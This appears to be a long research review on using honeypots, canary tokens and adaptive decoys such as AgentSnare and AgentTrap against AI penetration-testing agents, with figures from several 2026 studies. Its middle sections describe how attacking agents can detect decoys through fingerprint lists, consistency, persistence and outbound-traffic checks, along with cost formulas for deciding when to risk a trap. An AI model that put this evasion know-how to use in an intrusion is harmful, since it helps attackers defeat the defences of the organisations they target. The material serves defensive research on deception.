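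To measure distraction, Kahlhofer and colleagues showed the same person a real weakness with and without a trap added to the text. People were about 22% less likely to mark the real weakness when the trap was there. This figure is based on only five kinds of trap, two of which had a significant effect individually. Both were fake headers placed near a genuinely outdated version of the server's software.

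### The same questions put to 21 models

Prinos, Brush and Denton work at Horizon3, whose chief executive thinks good deception can make AI attackers obsolete. In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (June 2026), they put the same 174 questions to 21 language models from ten providers. The company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), gives a total of 10,962 decisions, which is three answers per model to each question.

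The models marked the trap for exploitation 78.5% of the time, more than twice the rate for people. Even the most cautious model, Kimi K2 Thinking, did so 61% of the time. The difference held for every kind of text, from lists of web requests (70% for models, 30% for people) to server configuration files (87% and 54%). Obvious bait worked especially well on the models, which took conspicuous passwords and keys 83–100% of the time, while people recognised the same bait as a trap 46–66% of the time.

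The models were also much better than people at finding real weaknesses, identifying 77.6% of them compared with 44%. Adding a trap didn't distract the models, as the 9.9% increase in how often they marked the real weakness wasn't statistically significant. In the small firm's network, such an attacker would try the planted password and still go after the real backup server, so the decoy would alert the firm without diverting the attack.

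When a model named a trap in its written reasoning, it went on to attack it 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Prinos and colleagues call this the recognition-action gap. Claude Opus 4.8 named traps in 98% of cases and attacked them in 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick named them in 10% and attacked them in 68%. Across all 21 models, how often a model named traps had almost no correlation with how often it attacked them (rank correlation 0.08, p = 0.73).

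### How much the models had recognised

That correlation compares models with one another, so it can't show whether a model is less likely to attack a trap it has named than one it has missed. The percentages suggest that naming a trap makes a small difference. If models attacked 73.4% of the traps they named and 78.5% of all traps, they must have attacked more than 78.5% of the traps they didn't name.

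In some of the published examples, the model failed to detect the trap it attacked, so these examples don't show a model recognising a trap and attacking it anyway. Kimi K2.5 correctly described two lines as decoys and then attacked a different line, which it had taken for a valuable server. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a line after writing that nothing in the text looked like deliberate bait.

Claude Opus 4.7 is a better example. It saw an extremely old version number for Apache, a common web server, considered that it might be a honeypot, and decided that it was "worth probing" anyway. This looks like a sensible gamble, because Kahlhofer and colleagues include the same version number among their real weaknesses and acknowledge that a reader often can't tell a trap from a real weakness without more context.

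A model's high rate of identifying traps also means little unless we know how often it raises false alarms. People wrongly marked something as a trap in 9% of the ordinary texts, but *Hacking the Hackers* gives no equivalent figure for the models. The warned agent that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested flagged 94% of harmless material. A model that suspects nearly everything will flag nearly every trap, but it can't use those suspicions to choose between targets.

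Exploit marks have a similar problem, because an answer counts as falling for the trap if any exploit mark lands on the trap, however many other lines the participant marks. If one of ten files in a list is a trap, a participant who marks two files at random will hit it 20% of the time, and one who marks eight will hit it 80% of the time. The second participant will also find far more of the real weaknesses.

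The models marked traps and real weaknesses at almost the same rate (78.5% and 77.6%), which looks rather like an attacker going after everything that seems exploitable. People distinguished between the two slightly better, marking traps at a rate of 37% and real weaknesses at 44%. Kahlhofer and colleagues checked whether their participants were marking everything, and found that only 0.19% of answers had a mark on every line. But unlike people, a model answering a questionnaire has no reason to save effort.

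### What it costs to touch a trap

The questionnaire had no penalty for marking a trap, and Kahlhofer and colleagues never told people whether their marks were correct. *Hacking the Hackers* describes no penalty for the AI version either, and the format left little room for one. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered a single fixed prompt in one turn, without tools or memory. No defender could respond to a wrong answer, and there were no later steps for it to affect.

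A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a probability *p* that a target is a trap. A real target is worth *B* to the attacker, and touching a trap costs *C*. The attack is worthwhile on average when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*,

which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*). If touching a trap costs nothing, the right-hand side equals 1, so the attacker should go ahead at any level of suspicion short of certainty. If an alarm costs as much as a real target is worth, the attacker should stop once a trap is more likely than not. If it costs nine times as much, a 10% suspicion is enough.

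A model in the questionnaire could therefore be 90% sure that an item was bait and still lose nothing by marking it. This would look like a failure to act on what it knew, but it would also be the best strategy for finding real weaknesses.

Other experiments have set penalties for mistakes. In *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021), people played hackers stealing files from a network of 40 systems and were told they would receive an "equivalent penalty" for attacking a deceptive one. Limited resources can create similar pressure to avoid decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) argues that identifying fake targets is particularly important for an attacker with few resources, and objects that researchers often treat the ability to recognise deception as fixed.

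### A lasting trait, or no reason to care

One explanation for the recognition-action gap is that it is a lasting trait of language models. They learn much of what they know about hacking from competitions, where most clues are there for the player to use, so they may habitually attack anything promising even when they are a little suspicious of it. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) also argues that attack agents have to explore and follow promising leads to find a way in, so it should be very difficult to train one that attacks extremely well and doesn't fall for deception. Tracebit admits to being "naturally biased". If the argument is right, even much stronger models will keep setting off alarms.

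The models may instead have attacked traps because nobody had given them a reason to avoid setting off alarms. If so, an operator could narrow the gap by explaining in the prompt that an alarm ends the operation, or by building a harness that penalises the agent for triggering one.

GLM 5.3 and ARTEX show that agents with tools can also continue after recognising a trap, so the gap isn't just a product of the questionnaire. But these agents had little to lose by continuing, so their behaviour doesn't settle the question.

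Results for successive versions of the same model are some evidence that taking the bait is not a fixed trait. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Claude Opus 4.6 took the bait 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%. GPT-5.4 took it 82% of the time and GPT-5.5 72%. Kimi's rate rose, however, from 61% for K2 Thinking to 92% for the later K2.5. This is a small sample of model families, and 72% is still about twice the human rate. But Tracebit also reports that more capable models were harder to deceive, and all the models in the questionnaire are older than GPT-6 Astra.

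Instructions can also greatly change what a model does with the same evidence. Cordeiro and colleagues changed only their agents' prompt, giving them rules for recognising honeypots, and the share of honeypots the agents correctly identified rose from 19% to 97%.

An agent's choice of targets also matters, and a questionnaire can't measure it because the questionnaire puts the bait in front of the model. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model tools and a web service to attack. The service contained several decoys and one genuine leak of a secret key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent found the real key and reached its goal in six requests without opening any decoys. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a planted one, and a different small model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. These agents used whatever they came across that seemed to lead to the goal, whether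 or not it was bait.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same agents with and without a penalty. With the penalty, the first alarm would end the run, and the agent would be told this in advance. If agents facing the penalty still attacked traps they had confidently identified, a lasting trait would be much more likely.

### Warning an AI agent about decoys

Tracebit has come closest to repeating Tularosa with AI attackers. Its researchers gave ten frontier models limited access to a company AWS account and measured how often and how quickly they gained full administrator rights. As in the human study, they tested both decoys and warnings. They compared attacks on the account with and without canaries, and also tested the effect of telling an agent that deception might be present.

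*Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) reports a study of 951 attack runs in which the agents took an average of 14 minutes to become administrators. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account, a canary alerted the defender before the attack succeeded. The median warning came 8 minutes before the attacker's first critical action.

According to Brucato, telling an agent about possible deception could "dramatically cut full compromise". Tracebit later wrote that warned agents were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes, and hrbrmstr mentions a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7. Neither of Tracebit's announcements gives a percentage, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

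This seems to conflict with the questionnaire, where suspicion barely affected what the models did. hrbrmstr reports that Prinos and colleagues noticed the conflict and suggest that the test environment, the prompts, the types of deception or some other difference could explain it. They want a further study to find out which.

The prompts probably explain part of it. The questionnaire asks models to mark traps, so every model that answered it already knew there might be traps. Models took the bait 78.5% of the time after this kind of warning, and there was no unwarned group to show how much higher the rate would have been without it.

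The two studies also measured different outcomes. Prinos and colleagues counted how often a model chose the bait, while Tracebit counted how often an agent took over the account. In Tularosa, warned people attacked more decoys but made less progress. A warned AI agent could do the same if it set off a canary early and then used up its time checking real targets or gave up on them, so both results could be correct.

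The fake security report that labelled real assets as canaries makes this more plausible. Among the four models that did worse with it, runs that reached any objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40, according to Tracebit. A general warning might have a similar but weaker effect, because real networks contain many things that look suspicious.

The warning result suggests that models can resist bait. In almost all the successful attacks, the agent had already set off a canary, which evidently didn't stop it. If the warned agents faced the same conditions, the warning alone changed their behaviour, even though setting off an alarm still had no consequences. A real penalty might change their behaviour more.

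But in these tests the caution made attacks less successful. Adding only a vague warning may make an agent fail more often, but without the warning it runs into canaries. Tracebit's result therefore doesn't suggest that defenders lose their advantage as soon as attackers expect deception. That could change if an agent can tell which items are fake, because it could avoid those and attack the rest normally.

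Tracebit points out that defenders can't use the warning directly, since they don't write the attacker's prompt. But they can put a warning where an agent will read it. For example, they could truthfully state in a login banner that the network contains decoys, without identifying any. Unlike the fake report, the banner wouldn't point to anything valuable. The warning in Tularosa was about equally vague, and it worked best on people when the network actually contained decoys. An AI agent might ignore a warning in a banner that it would have believed in its operator's instructions.

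A well-informed attacker's best response also depends on what it has to lose. Suppose an intruder finds ten equally convincing passwords and knows that one is planted. Each has a 10% chance of being the trap, so by the earlier formula one is worth trying unless the loss from an alarm would be more than nine times the gain from a working password. A criminal running cheap agents against thousands of companies can easily accept that risk, because losing one target matters little, but a spy who has spent months getting into a particular ministry may not. The defender can make the choice harder by adding false passwords. With as many false passwords as real ones, the risk rises to 50%, and trying one is worthwhile only if the gain from a working password exceeds the loss from an alarm.

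## Checks an attacking agent can add

An agent given only a vague warning knows that something may be fake but not how to identify it. Its operator can also give it specific ways to recognise a decoy, which is the best reason to think deception is only a temporary advantage.

Most honeypots are imitations, so an intruder can identify one from a single detail that the defender got wrong. Researchers who find such a detail usually publish it, and a harness developer can then write ordinary code that checks every machine for it before the model decides what to attack. The check costs very little to run and can work with a cheap model as well as an expensive one.

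Language models may also make the flaws easier to find. Bridges and colleagues describe Beekeeper, a system that uses a language model to look for unrealistic behaviour in honeypots, and conclude that AI attackers could do the same automatically. A honeypot that no researcher has studied would then be less safe than it is now. If this argument is right, decoys have done well in many experiments mainly because the attackers had no such checks.

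### Four kinds of check

The simplest check compares a machine with a list of known honeypot fingerprints. Many popular honeypots are open source, and operators often install them with the default settings, so thousands of copies show the same greeting, user accounts and files. This check is also the easiest to defeat. Bridges and colleagues cite experiments in which new greetings, files and network services made Cowrie, a widely used honeypot that imitates a remote-login server, significantly harder to detect.

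An agent can also test whether a machine's answers are consistent. A small household device shouldn't be running several databases, and a powerful server shouldn't have very little memory. The agent can time the responses too, because some imitations answer much more slowly than a real machine would. Unlike a list of fingerprints, these checks can expose a honeypot that nobody has seen before. Some defenders now use language models to write a honeypot's replies, which makes the text more varied and believable. But the model can contradict its earlier replies, and it can't change how the underlying machine handles network traffic.

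A third check is whether changes persist. If an intruder creates a file on a real computer, the file is normally still there an hour later. A honeypot that only produces plausible replies may have no record of it. The defender can fix this by storing every change and building later replies from that record, or by using a real computer as the honeypot.

Finally, an agent can check whether its actions have effects outside the machine. A honeypot can report that it has sent a file without sending anything, but an attacker who controls the destination will notice that nothing arrived. More realistic text doesn't solve this problem, which Bridges and colleagues count among the limits that language-model honeypots can't overcome.

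A single clue that a system is a decoy often proves little. A slow reply may come from an overloaded server, and an empty home directory may belong to a new employee. An agent can combine several such clues and become fairly confident, even if it would ignore each one alone.

All these checks require the agent to contact the machine, which is enough to set off an alarm on a honeypot like the small firm's fake backup server. The checks are a greater threat to decoys meant to divert an intruder, waste its time or record its methods. They don't help the agent recognise a planted password.

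### The same agent with and without the fingerprints

Cordeiro and colleagues built a penetration-testing framework called Rouxii to measure how much this knowledge helps an AI attacker. The language model chooses the probes and decides whether each service is real, but fixed programs run the probes. A given probe therefore returns the same output from the same target, whichever model requested it.

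The researchers compared two versions of the agent that had the same models, tools and targets. The unaware version received only the raw output of each probe. The aware version also received an explanation of any known honeypot fingerprints in that output and a rule for classifying the service.

On the target machine, a remote-login service could be real, fake or absent, and each of two honeypots imitating industrial equipment could be present or absent. Of the 12 possible combinations, the researchers dropped the one with nothing to detect. They ran three open models through the remaining eleven network setups twelve times. These runs and tests of two existing harnesses, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, produced 1,544 reports.

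The table shows how often each version correctly identified a honeypot service.

| Model | Unaware version | Aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6 | 16% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 91% |
| All three | 19% (189 of 1,008) | 97% (979 of 1,008) |

The unaware agents had almost the same evidence as the aware agents but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. On the industrial honeypots, the telltale fingerprints appeared in 853 of 857 cases for the unaware agents and in all 861 cases for the aware agents. But the unaware agents identified only 11% of these honeypots, compared with 97% for the aware agents.

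Gemma 4 is the clearest example. Without help, it recognised the fake login service all 48 times but missed the industrial honeypots all 288 times. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to training data, which covers common login services much better than industrial equipment. A future model that knows more about industrial equipment might not need the explanation.

The aware agents also raised fewer false alarms, mistaking the real login service for a honeypot in one of 142 cases (0.7%), compared with seven of 142 (4.9%) for the unaware version. Unlike the warned agent that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested, Rouxii's agents had precise information and could avoid the fakes without giving up the real target.

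But all 142 cases involved the same real service in a tidy laboratory. Company networks contain old, misconfigured and half-abandoned machines, some of which might look fake to the same agent. The experiment also included no real industrial equipment, so an agent that labelled every industrial service a honeypot, without looking at any evidence, would have got a perfect score on that part of the test. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a false-alarm rate for industrial devices, an important gap because the biggest improvement came there.

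The honeypots were also easy for a well-informed attacker to recognise. Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot are well-known open-source programs, and the prompt explained their fingerprints. Rouxii therefore tests an attacker who knows the honeypot's design. An agent facing a private or heavily modified honeypot wouldn't have this information, and its results might be closer to the unaware version's 19%. Still, the attacker needed only a longer prompt to go from 19% to 97%, and the models were small enough for the researchers to run on their own hardware. Unmodified copies of popular honeypots will probably stop fooling AI attackers once enough operators add the fingerprints to their agents' prompts.

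Less familiar decoys have held up better. Wang and colleagues ran Rouxii against decoys that change during the attack. It exploited no real target, although the share of its claimed successes that relied on decoy evidence fell to 77.6%, from 96.5% for an unwarned agent. Roh and colleagues told their attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and verify them, but the router still diverted attackers to the isolated clone.

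In the Rouxii experiment, PentestGPT gave a verdict on only 38% of the honeypots, often because it used general-purpose network tools that never sent the kind of message an industrial device would answer. It then kept probing the silent connection. With DeepSeek-R1, a run took almost two and a half hours on average, while the unaware version of Rouxii needed about five minutes. The honeypots delayed this poorly equipped agent whether or not it believed they were real. Suitable tools would remove that delay, even if the agent never suspected a decoy.

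Agents that knew about fingerprints also changed their plans more often when warned about honeypots. After each run, the researchers asked the agent for its next step twice, first without a warning and then after telling it that honeypots were present. After the warning, agents that knew about fingerprints switched to avoiding 40.1% of the targets they had planned to attack, compared with 23.0% for agents that didn't. These figures include real targets as well as fake ones, so some of this caution may have made the attacker miss a real opening. An agent that recognises a honeypot can also attack it, for example to disable it or falsify the information it collects.

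### Deciding which machines to enter

An attacker doesn't have to identify every honeypot as long as it avoids using too many resources on them. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xinhong Xie and three colleagues at Pennsylvania State University gave an attack agent a fixed budget for using its model and a choice of 20 machines, of which eight were honeypots and twelve were genuine machines with deliberate vulnerabilities. The agent ran on o3-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from early 2025.

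Before the agent enters a machine, a fixed program examines how the machine handles network protocols and compares the result with profiles of honeypots and real systems. The program rejects the machine only if two separate probes indicate a honeypot. This check caught four of the eight honeypots and rejected none of the twelve real machines. A simpler check of the greeting text caught three honeypots and wrongly rejected one real machine.

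A second check begins once the agent controls a machine. The agent first tests whether the machine behaves like a working computer, with consistent answers and changes that persist. It then tests whether traffic from the machine reaches a collector that the attacker controls. This check identified all eight honeypots and accepted all eight genuine machines in the same test. Average spending per honeypot entered was $0.042, down from $0.500 with no stopping rule.

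Between the two checks, the agent has to decide which machines are worth entering. Let *q* be the chance that a machine is real, *V* the value of a real machine and *C* the cost of entering a decoy. The agent should proceed when

*q* × *V* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

The agent applies the earlier rule for touching a suspected trap, but now estimates the odds from its own checks. Xie and colleagues use the first check's score for *q*, the severity of the machine's vulnerability for *V*, and a figure based on earlier losses to honeypots for *C*. The score isn't a true probability, so their formula is better for ranking machines than for predicting what the attacker will gain.

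Under the rule, the second check also changes which machines the agent should enter. Suppose a real machine is worth $1 to the attacker. If entering a decoy costs $0.50, the agent should enter only when the chance that the machine is real is above one in three. If the second check cuts the loss to $0.042, a chance of about 4% is enough. An attacker that loses little money on each decoy should therefore enter more machines that it thinks are probably fake.

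That policy makes sense when wasted model time is the only cost, and it is the only one Xie and colleagues count. The policy could be disastrous on a network where honeypots raise alarms. Suppose an alarm costs the attacker $10, ten times the value of a real machine. The agent should then enter only if it is at least 91% sure the machine is real. After the first check, 12 of the remaining 16 machines were real, so a random pick would have only a 75% chance of being real. The agent would need better evidence before entering, and the second check comes too late to provide it.

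Even without alarms, the benefit over a whole attack was modest. With a budget of $5, the agent using the full method gained confirmed access to 11 of a possible 12 genuine machines over three runs. An agent that divided its budget evenly among the machines got into nine, and one that chose at random got into seven. With a budget of $1, all three methods did equally badly. The full method wasted an average of $0.18 per run on honeypots at the $5 level, only a few cents less than the others. Three runs per budget are too few to say much about the size of the advantage.

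The most important part of the method turned out to be a spending rule that has little to do with recognising honeypots. The agent lowers a machine's priority as it spends more money on that machine, and lowers it more sharply when spending is ahead of plan. Without this rule, the agent got into only one genuine machine in three runs, because it kept spending on the same machines.

A similar limit could help against the time-wasting traps that Tracebit tested. An agent with a spending limit would eventually abandon an endless supply of fake data, whether or not it detected the data was fake. The limit would also make it abandon some difficult real targets.

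### Why a safe honeypot can give itself away

The perfect score after entry depends on how Xie and colleagues set up the network. They blocked outgoing traffic to the attacker's collector from every honeypot and allowed it from every genuine machine, so blocked traffic was a completely reliable sign of a honeypot in this network. The combined result doesn't show how many of the eight honeypots the agent would have caught from their behaviour alone.

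The setup favoured the attacker, but it reflects a real problem for defenders. A honeypot is a computer set up for criminals to take over. Without restrictions, they could use it to attack other people, and its owner could be liable for the damage. Defenders therefore can't let their honeypots take part in real attacks. In 2006, Zou and Cunningham pointed out in *Honeypot-Aware Advanced Botnet Construction and Maintenance* that attackers can exploit this by testing whether a captured machine will take part in an attack.

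An attacker can test whether a machine is a honeypot by ordering it to attack a target that the attacker secretly owns, and watching what arrives. The defender can't tell this target from a genuine victim, so letting the honeypot carry out the order may harm somebody. If the honeypot refuses, or sends only harmless traffic, the attacker has good reason to think it is a honeypot.

This dilemma is harder to get rid of than a fingerprint, because better imitation doesn't help. A real computer can pass every test of consistency and persistence, but a defender who uses one as a honeypot still has to contain the intruder. Of all the checks, this one most strongly supports the view that honeypots' advantage over AI attackers is temporary.

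Defenders can counter this by restricting real systems in the same way. A company's database or backup server often has no need to open connections to the internet. In the break-in that Microsoft analysed, direct connections from real servers to the outside failed, so an agent that relied on the outgoing-traffic check would have dismissed those valuable servers as honeypots.

The value of the check depends on how common such restrictions are on real machines. Suppose one machine in five is a honeypot and every honeypot blocks outgoing traffic. If no real machine blocks it, a blocked connection proves the machine is a honeypot. If half the real machines block it, the chance that a blocked machine is a honeypot is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three. If all of them block it, the chance is 20%, the same as before the check.

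These restrictions are worth having anyway, since they make it harder for an intruder to send stolen data out. But a firm can't apply them to employees' laptops, which need the internet, so a fake laptop without access would look odd. The defender should therefore imitate machines that are normally restricted, such as backup servers. A honeypot's connections inside the network must also be limited, so that an intruder can't use it to attack neighbouring machines. It will stand out less if the real servers can't freely connect to one another either.

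### Making real systems look like decoys

Defenders can also confuse these checks by making ordinary computers look like honeypots. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) suggested this as a way to get attackers to leave those computers alone. The owner could plant traces of honeypot software, keep unusually few files on the machine or slow down some of its responses.

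They worked out when such a disguise should drive an attacker away. In their example, it takes 1 minute to examine a new machine and 30 minutes to break into it, and a honeypot is worth only 20% as much to the attacker as a real machine. If the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the current machine is a honeypot, its average value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60% of a real machine's. Starting again elsewhere takes 31 minutes, and 60% of that is 18.6. The attacker should leave if finishing the break-in would take more than about 18.6 minutes.

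This calculation assumes that any other computer would do just as well, which isn't true for a spy with one particular target. Rowe and colleagues also accept that a few attackers may stay to fight a honeypot because they are angry or enjoy the challenge.

An attacker could add a further check to tell disguised real machines from true honeypots. With the same example figures, Rowe and colleagues calculated that if 10% of machines were disguised, this check would be worthwhile only if it took less than 0.43 minutes, about 26 seconds. They thought a good check would take much longer. If half of all machines were disguised, attackers would have a strong reason to check. Automation may make checking worthwhile more often, because an agent can test many machines at once and a slow check matters less to it than to a human. Disguise could then stop being useful when a smaller share of machines is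 disguised than Rowe and colleagues expected.

The field evidence from Rowe and colleagues is weak. They put honeypots on the open internet, recorded attacks over 46 weeks and gradually made the machines look more like honeypots. Attacks generally became fewer and less varied, but this may be because new machines tend to attract a burst of attention that fades. Rowe and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

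An AI attacker with a fixed list of decoy fingerprints might be easier to deter than a person. If the harness instructs the agent to skip anything that matches the list, a defender who has read the list can add one of those fingerprints to the real backup server. Neither Cordeiro and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested their agents on real systems disguised as decoys. The closest evidence is Tracebit's fake security report, which stopped some models almost completely but not Astra.

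Like that report, a disguise could help an attacker who sees through it, because it could show which machines are valuable. A firm should therefore disguise some unimportant machines as well.

If attackers learn about the disguises and start ignoring the fingerprints, the defender still benefits because those attackers will also enter more real honeypots, as Rowe and colleagues pointed out. They suggest that rumours of fake honeypots could have some of the same effect, even if nobody has installed one.

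## Decoys that respond to the attacker

Fingerprint checks work because most decoys look the same to every visitor. An adaptive decoy varies between visitors because software builds or changes its contents during the attack. Static traps failed against 2026 agents because the agents ignored bait unrelated to their task and quickly disproved claims that were easy to check. An adaptive decoy could also avoid these problems.

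Adaptive decoys are the best reason to think deception can keep pace with AI attackers. Defenders see every request that reaches the decoy and control every reply, so they can offer whatever the agent seems to be looking for at that moment. They can also use language models, so progress in AI should improve the decoys as well as the attackers. And if they can move a detected attacker to a copy of the real system, they don't need the attacker to choose the decoy over the real system.

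### One request to a fake server

AgentSnare, the adaptive system that Wang and colleagues proposed as a replacement for static decoys, protects a web application by adding a fake server beside it. The agent first has to find the fake server, so a small program in front of the real application adds hints, such as comments in the page code and entries in the file that lists addresses search engines should skip. The hints lead to a maintenance login that needs no password. The program changes nothing else in the application, so any real vulnerability stays open to attack.

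Suppose an agent follows a hint, logs in and tries to read a file called ".env", where web applications often keep settings and passwords. The file doesn't exist yet, so a small language model proposes its contents. The model receives the request, the agent's earlier commands, a description of the real application and a ledger of every fact established so far about the fake server. It then writes a reply, which might include an internal database address and an account name. It also lists the facts that must be true for the reply to make sense, in this case that the file, the database and the account exist.

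The model can't add any of this to the fake server directly. Ordinary software, which Wang and colleagues call a virtual kernel, checks that the reply fits the command, agrees with the ledger, respects basic rules such as file permissions, and contains no real secrets. Another rule limits what each discovery can lead to, so a settings file may reveal a database password but not an unrelated way to gain administrator rights. If the proposal fails a check, the agent sees a failed command and the ledger stays unchanged.

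If the proposal passes, the kernel adds the facts to the ledger and shows the agent the file. If the agent opens the file again an hour later, it gets the same contents without another call to the language model, and any edits it has made are still there. If it tries to log in to the database with the account, the system builds the database in the same way.

This design deals with two of the weaknesses that give honeypots away, contradictory replies and changes that don't persist. It would probably still fail if an attacker checked whether commands had effects outside the fake server, which consists only of records and generated text.

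### Training against simulated attackers

A reply can be consistent and still give the agent no reason to stay, so Wang and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash played both the attacker and the decoy, with a separate prompt and history for each role.

In each round, the simulated attacker sent a request and the simulated defender wrote three possible replies. The kernel rejected any invalid replies, and the researchers sampled four possible next moves by the attacker for each one that remained. They kept the reply after which the attacker stayed in the decoy most often, and continued the attack from there. They broke ties in favour of replies that led the attacker into the new material and aroused less suspicion.

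This produced 24,807 chosen replies from 503 simulated attacks. The researchers used these replies to train Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on one graphics card. The training data included nothing from the applications in the later test, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wasn't one of the test attackers.

A defender could repeat this training whenever a new model learned to resist the decoy, using that model as the simulated attacker. But anyone with a copy of AgentSnare could train an agent to leave the decoy early by rewarding it for doing so. Wang and colleagues trained only the defender, so their results don't show which side would gain more.

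### Sixty pairs of agent and application

The test used the same four agents and 15 applications from the CVE-Bench benchmark as the test of 13 static traps. Wang and colleagues compared AgentSnare with Cowrie, whose fake file system is fixed in advance, and HoneyLLMd, which uses GPT-5.4-mini to adapt its replies. All three had the same hints and kind of login, so they differed only in what happened after the agent entered.

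The table shows how many of the 15 real applications each agent exploited in at least one of three attempts.

| Model behind the agent | No defence | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All four, out of 60 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

Only 29 of the 60 pairs show a benefit, because the agents failed on the other 31 even without a defence. The results also contain some noise, as MiniMax M3 exploited one more application with HoneyLLMd than with no defence. But noise can't explain a fall from 29 to 0. The drop from 13 to 0 for Claude Opus 4.6 is especially impressive because the 13 static traps had never stopped it.

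It's less clear why AgentSnare worked so completely, since it absorbed only 49.9% of the agents' tool calls, compared with 28.4% for HoneyLLMd and 15.6% for Cowrie. Many of the remaining calls went to the real application. Agents may have had less reason to keep looking for the real target because they thought they had already found it. Of the 724 times an agent submitted evidence that it had completed the attack, 648 (89.5%) relied on something from the decoy.

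The limit of 200 tool calls per attempt may also have helped the decoys. If half of an agent's calls go to a decoy, the agent needs about 400 calls to make 200 outside it. An operator could allow that many, or have somebody check the evidence and tell the agent to continue if it is fake.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered, using MiniMax-M3.1-Flash as the attacker.

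| Defence | Applications exploited, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna writing replies, without ledger or kernel | 4 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B with ledger and kernel | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna with ledger and kernel | 1 |
| Full AgentSnare | 0 |

The small trained model did at least as well as GPT-6 Luna, a stronger general-purpose model, and GPT-6 Luna did much better with the ledger and kernel than without them. This is encouraging for defenders, since ordinary code can keep a fake world consistent whether or not the model behind it improves. But the comparison between full AgentSnare and GPT-6 Luna with the same kernel comes from a single application. The weakest version let through four exploits even though it absorbed only 5.8 percentage points fewer tool calls than the full system. Since such a small change in the agents' behaviour went with such a large change in the outcome, I expect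 that repeating the experiment would produce at least a few successful attacks on the full system.

### AgentSnare against Rouxii

The four agents had no warning about decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that most earlier tests of deception also used attackers with no explicit means of recognising it. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test with Rouxii, Cordeiro and colleagues' agent, using GPT-5.4 as its model.

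Rouxii exploited none of the 15 applications with AgentSnare in place, one with HoneyLLMd and three with no defence. AgentSnare absorbed 39.6% of Rouxii's tool calls, slightly more than the 37.7% it absorbed from the unwarned GPT-5.4 agent.

Suspicion reduced the share of the agent's claims based on decoy evidence from 96.5% to 77.6%. The unwarned agent made six claims (of 172) that didn't rely on the decoy and Rouxii made 68 (of 304), but none of Rouxii's 68 reflected a real exploit.

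This is weaker evidence than the main result. GPT-5.4 exploited only three applications without any defence, and a fall from three to zero could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25 on an exact test of paired results). Claude Opus 4.6, which had exploited 13, would have been a much harder test.

Rouxii also expected deception without knowing this particular design, and a server invented during the attack needn't share the fingerprints of older honeypots. But AgentSnare has a fixed entrance. Every run in the experiment advertised the same maintenance address and passwordless login. An operator who had read the paper could tell an agent to ignore both, and the quality of the fake server behind them would then not matter. Defenders would have to vary the entrance between installations and make it hard to distinguish from the forgotten maintenance pages on real sites.

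AgentSnare is designed to keep an agent inside the decoy by always having another plausible lead ready. A spending limit like the one in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* should still make the agent move on, however good the leads look.

### A fake endpoint beside an easy target

Another adaptive system had a much smaller effect. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), a short paper from October, describes a fake endpoint (an address where a web application accepts requests) placed beside a real one with a database flaw. Ordinary visitors have no reason to use the fake endpoint, but an agent exploring the site will probably find it. A language model then writes replies based on the agent's earlier requests and the real application's behaviour. If the agent keeps probing, the replies become more promising, until one states that privileged access requires an API key.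 The aim is to make the agent hand over the key to its operator's AI account.

Eight attack harnesses, each with two models, made 48 attempts under each defence, three for each pairing of harness and model. AgentTrap reduced successful attacks on the real endpoint from 46 (95.8%) to 38 (79.2%), and captured the attacker's key in nine attempts (18.8%). With a fixed deceptive reply, 44 attacks succeeded.

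Most of the reduction came from two harnesses, CAI and PentestAgent, running the cheap DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. Without a defence, they succeeded in five of six attempts. With one, they never succeeded and leaked their keys every time. The harnesses running Claude models succeeded in 16 of 18 attempts, compared with 17 without a defence, and never leaked a key. According to Wang, Yu and Sun, these models recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials. Another harness, Strix, did not leak its key because its tools ran in a sandbox with no access to it.

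Here better models did see through an adaptive decoy, at least when it asked for something as suspicious as a key. Each combination was tried only three times, so the smaller differences mean little. For example, PentestGPT with Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded twice against AgentTrap but never against the fixed reply.

Much of the gap between AgentTrap's and AgentSnare's results may be because the real attack was easier in the AgentTrap test. Agents reached AgentTrap's real target in almost every undefended attempt, but exploited fewer than half of the pairs in the AgentSnare test. If an agent can find a real flaw quickly, a decoy that competes for its attention has little time to work.

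### How often agents recognise an AI-run honeypot

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), first published in May, directly measured how often agents notice that a language model is writing the replies, which neither of the experiments above did. The researchers gave language models the specifications of 16 small web applications, such as a login service and a shopping cart, and had the models answer every request as if the application existed. Attack agents received a specific goal, such as changing the administrator's password. Their prompt also warned that the application might be a honeypot and told them to report it and leave if they thought so.

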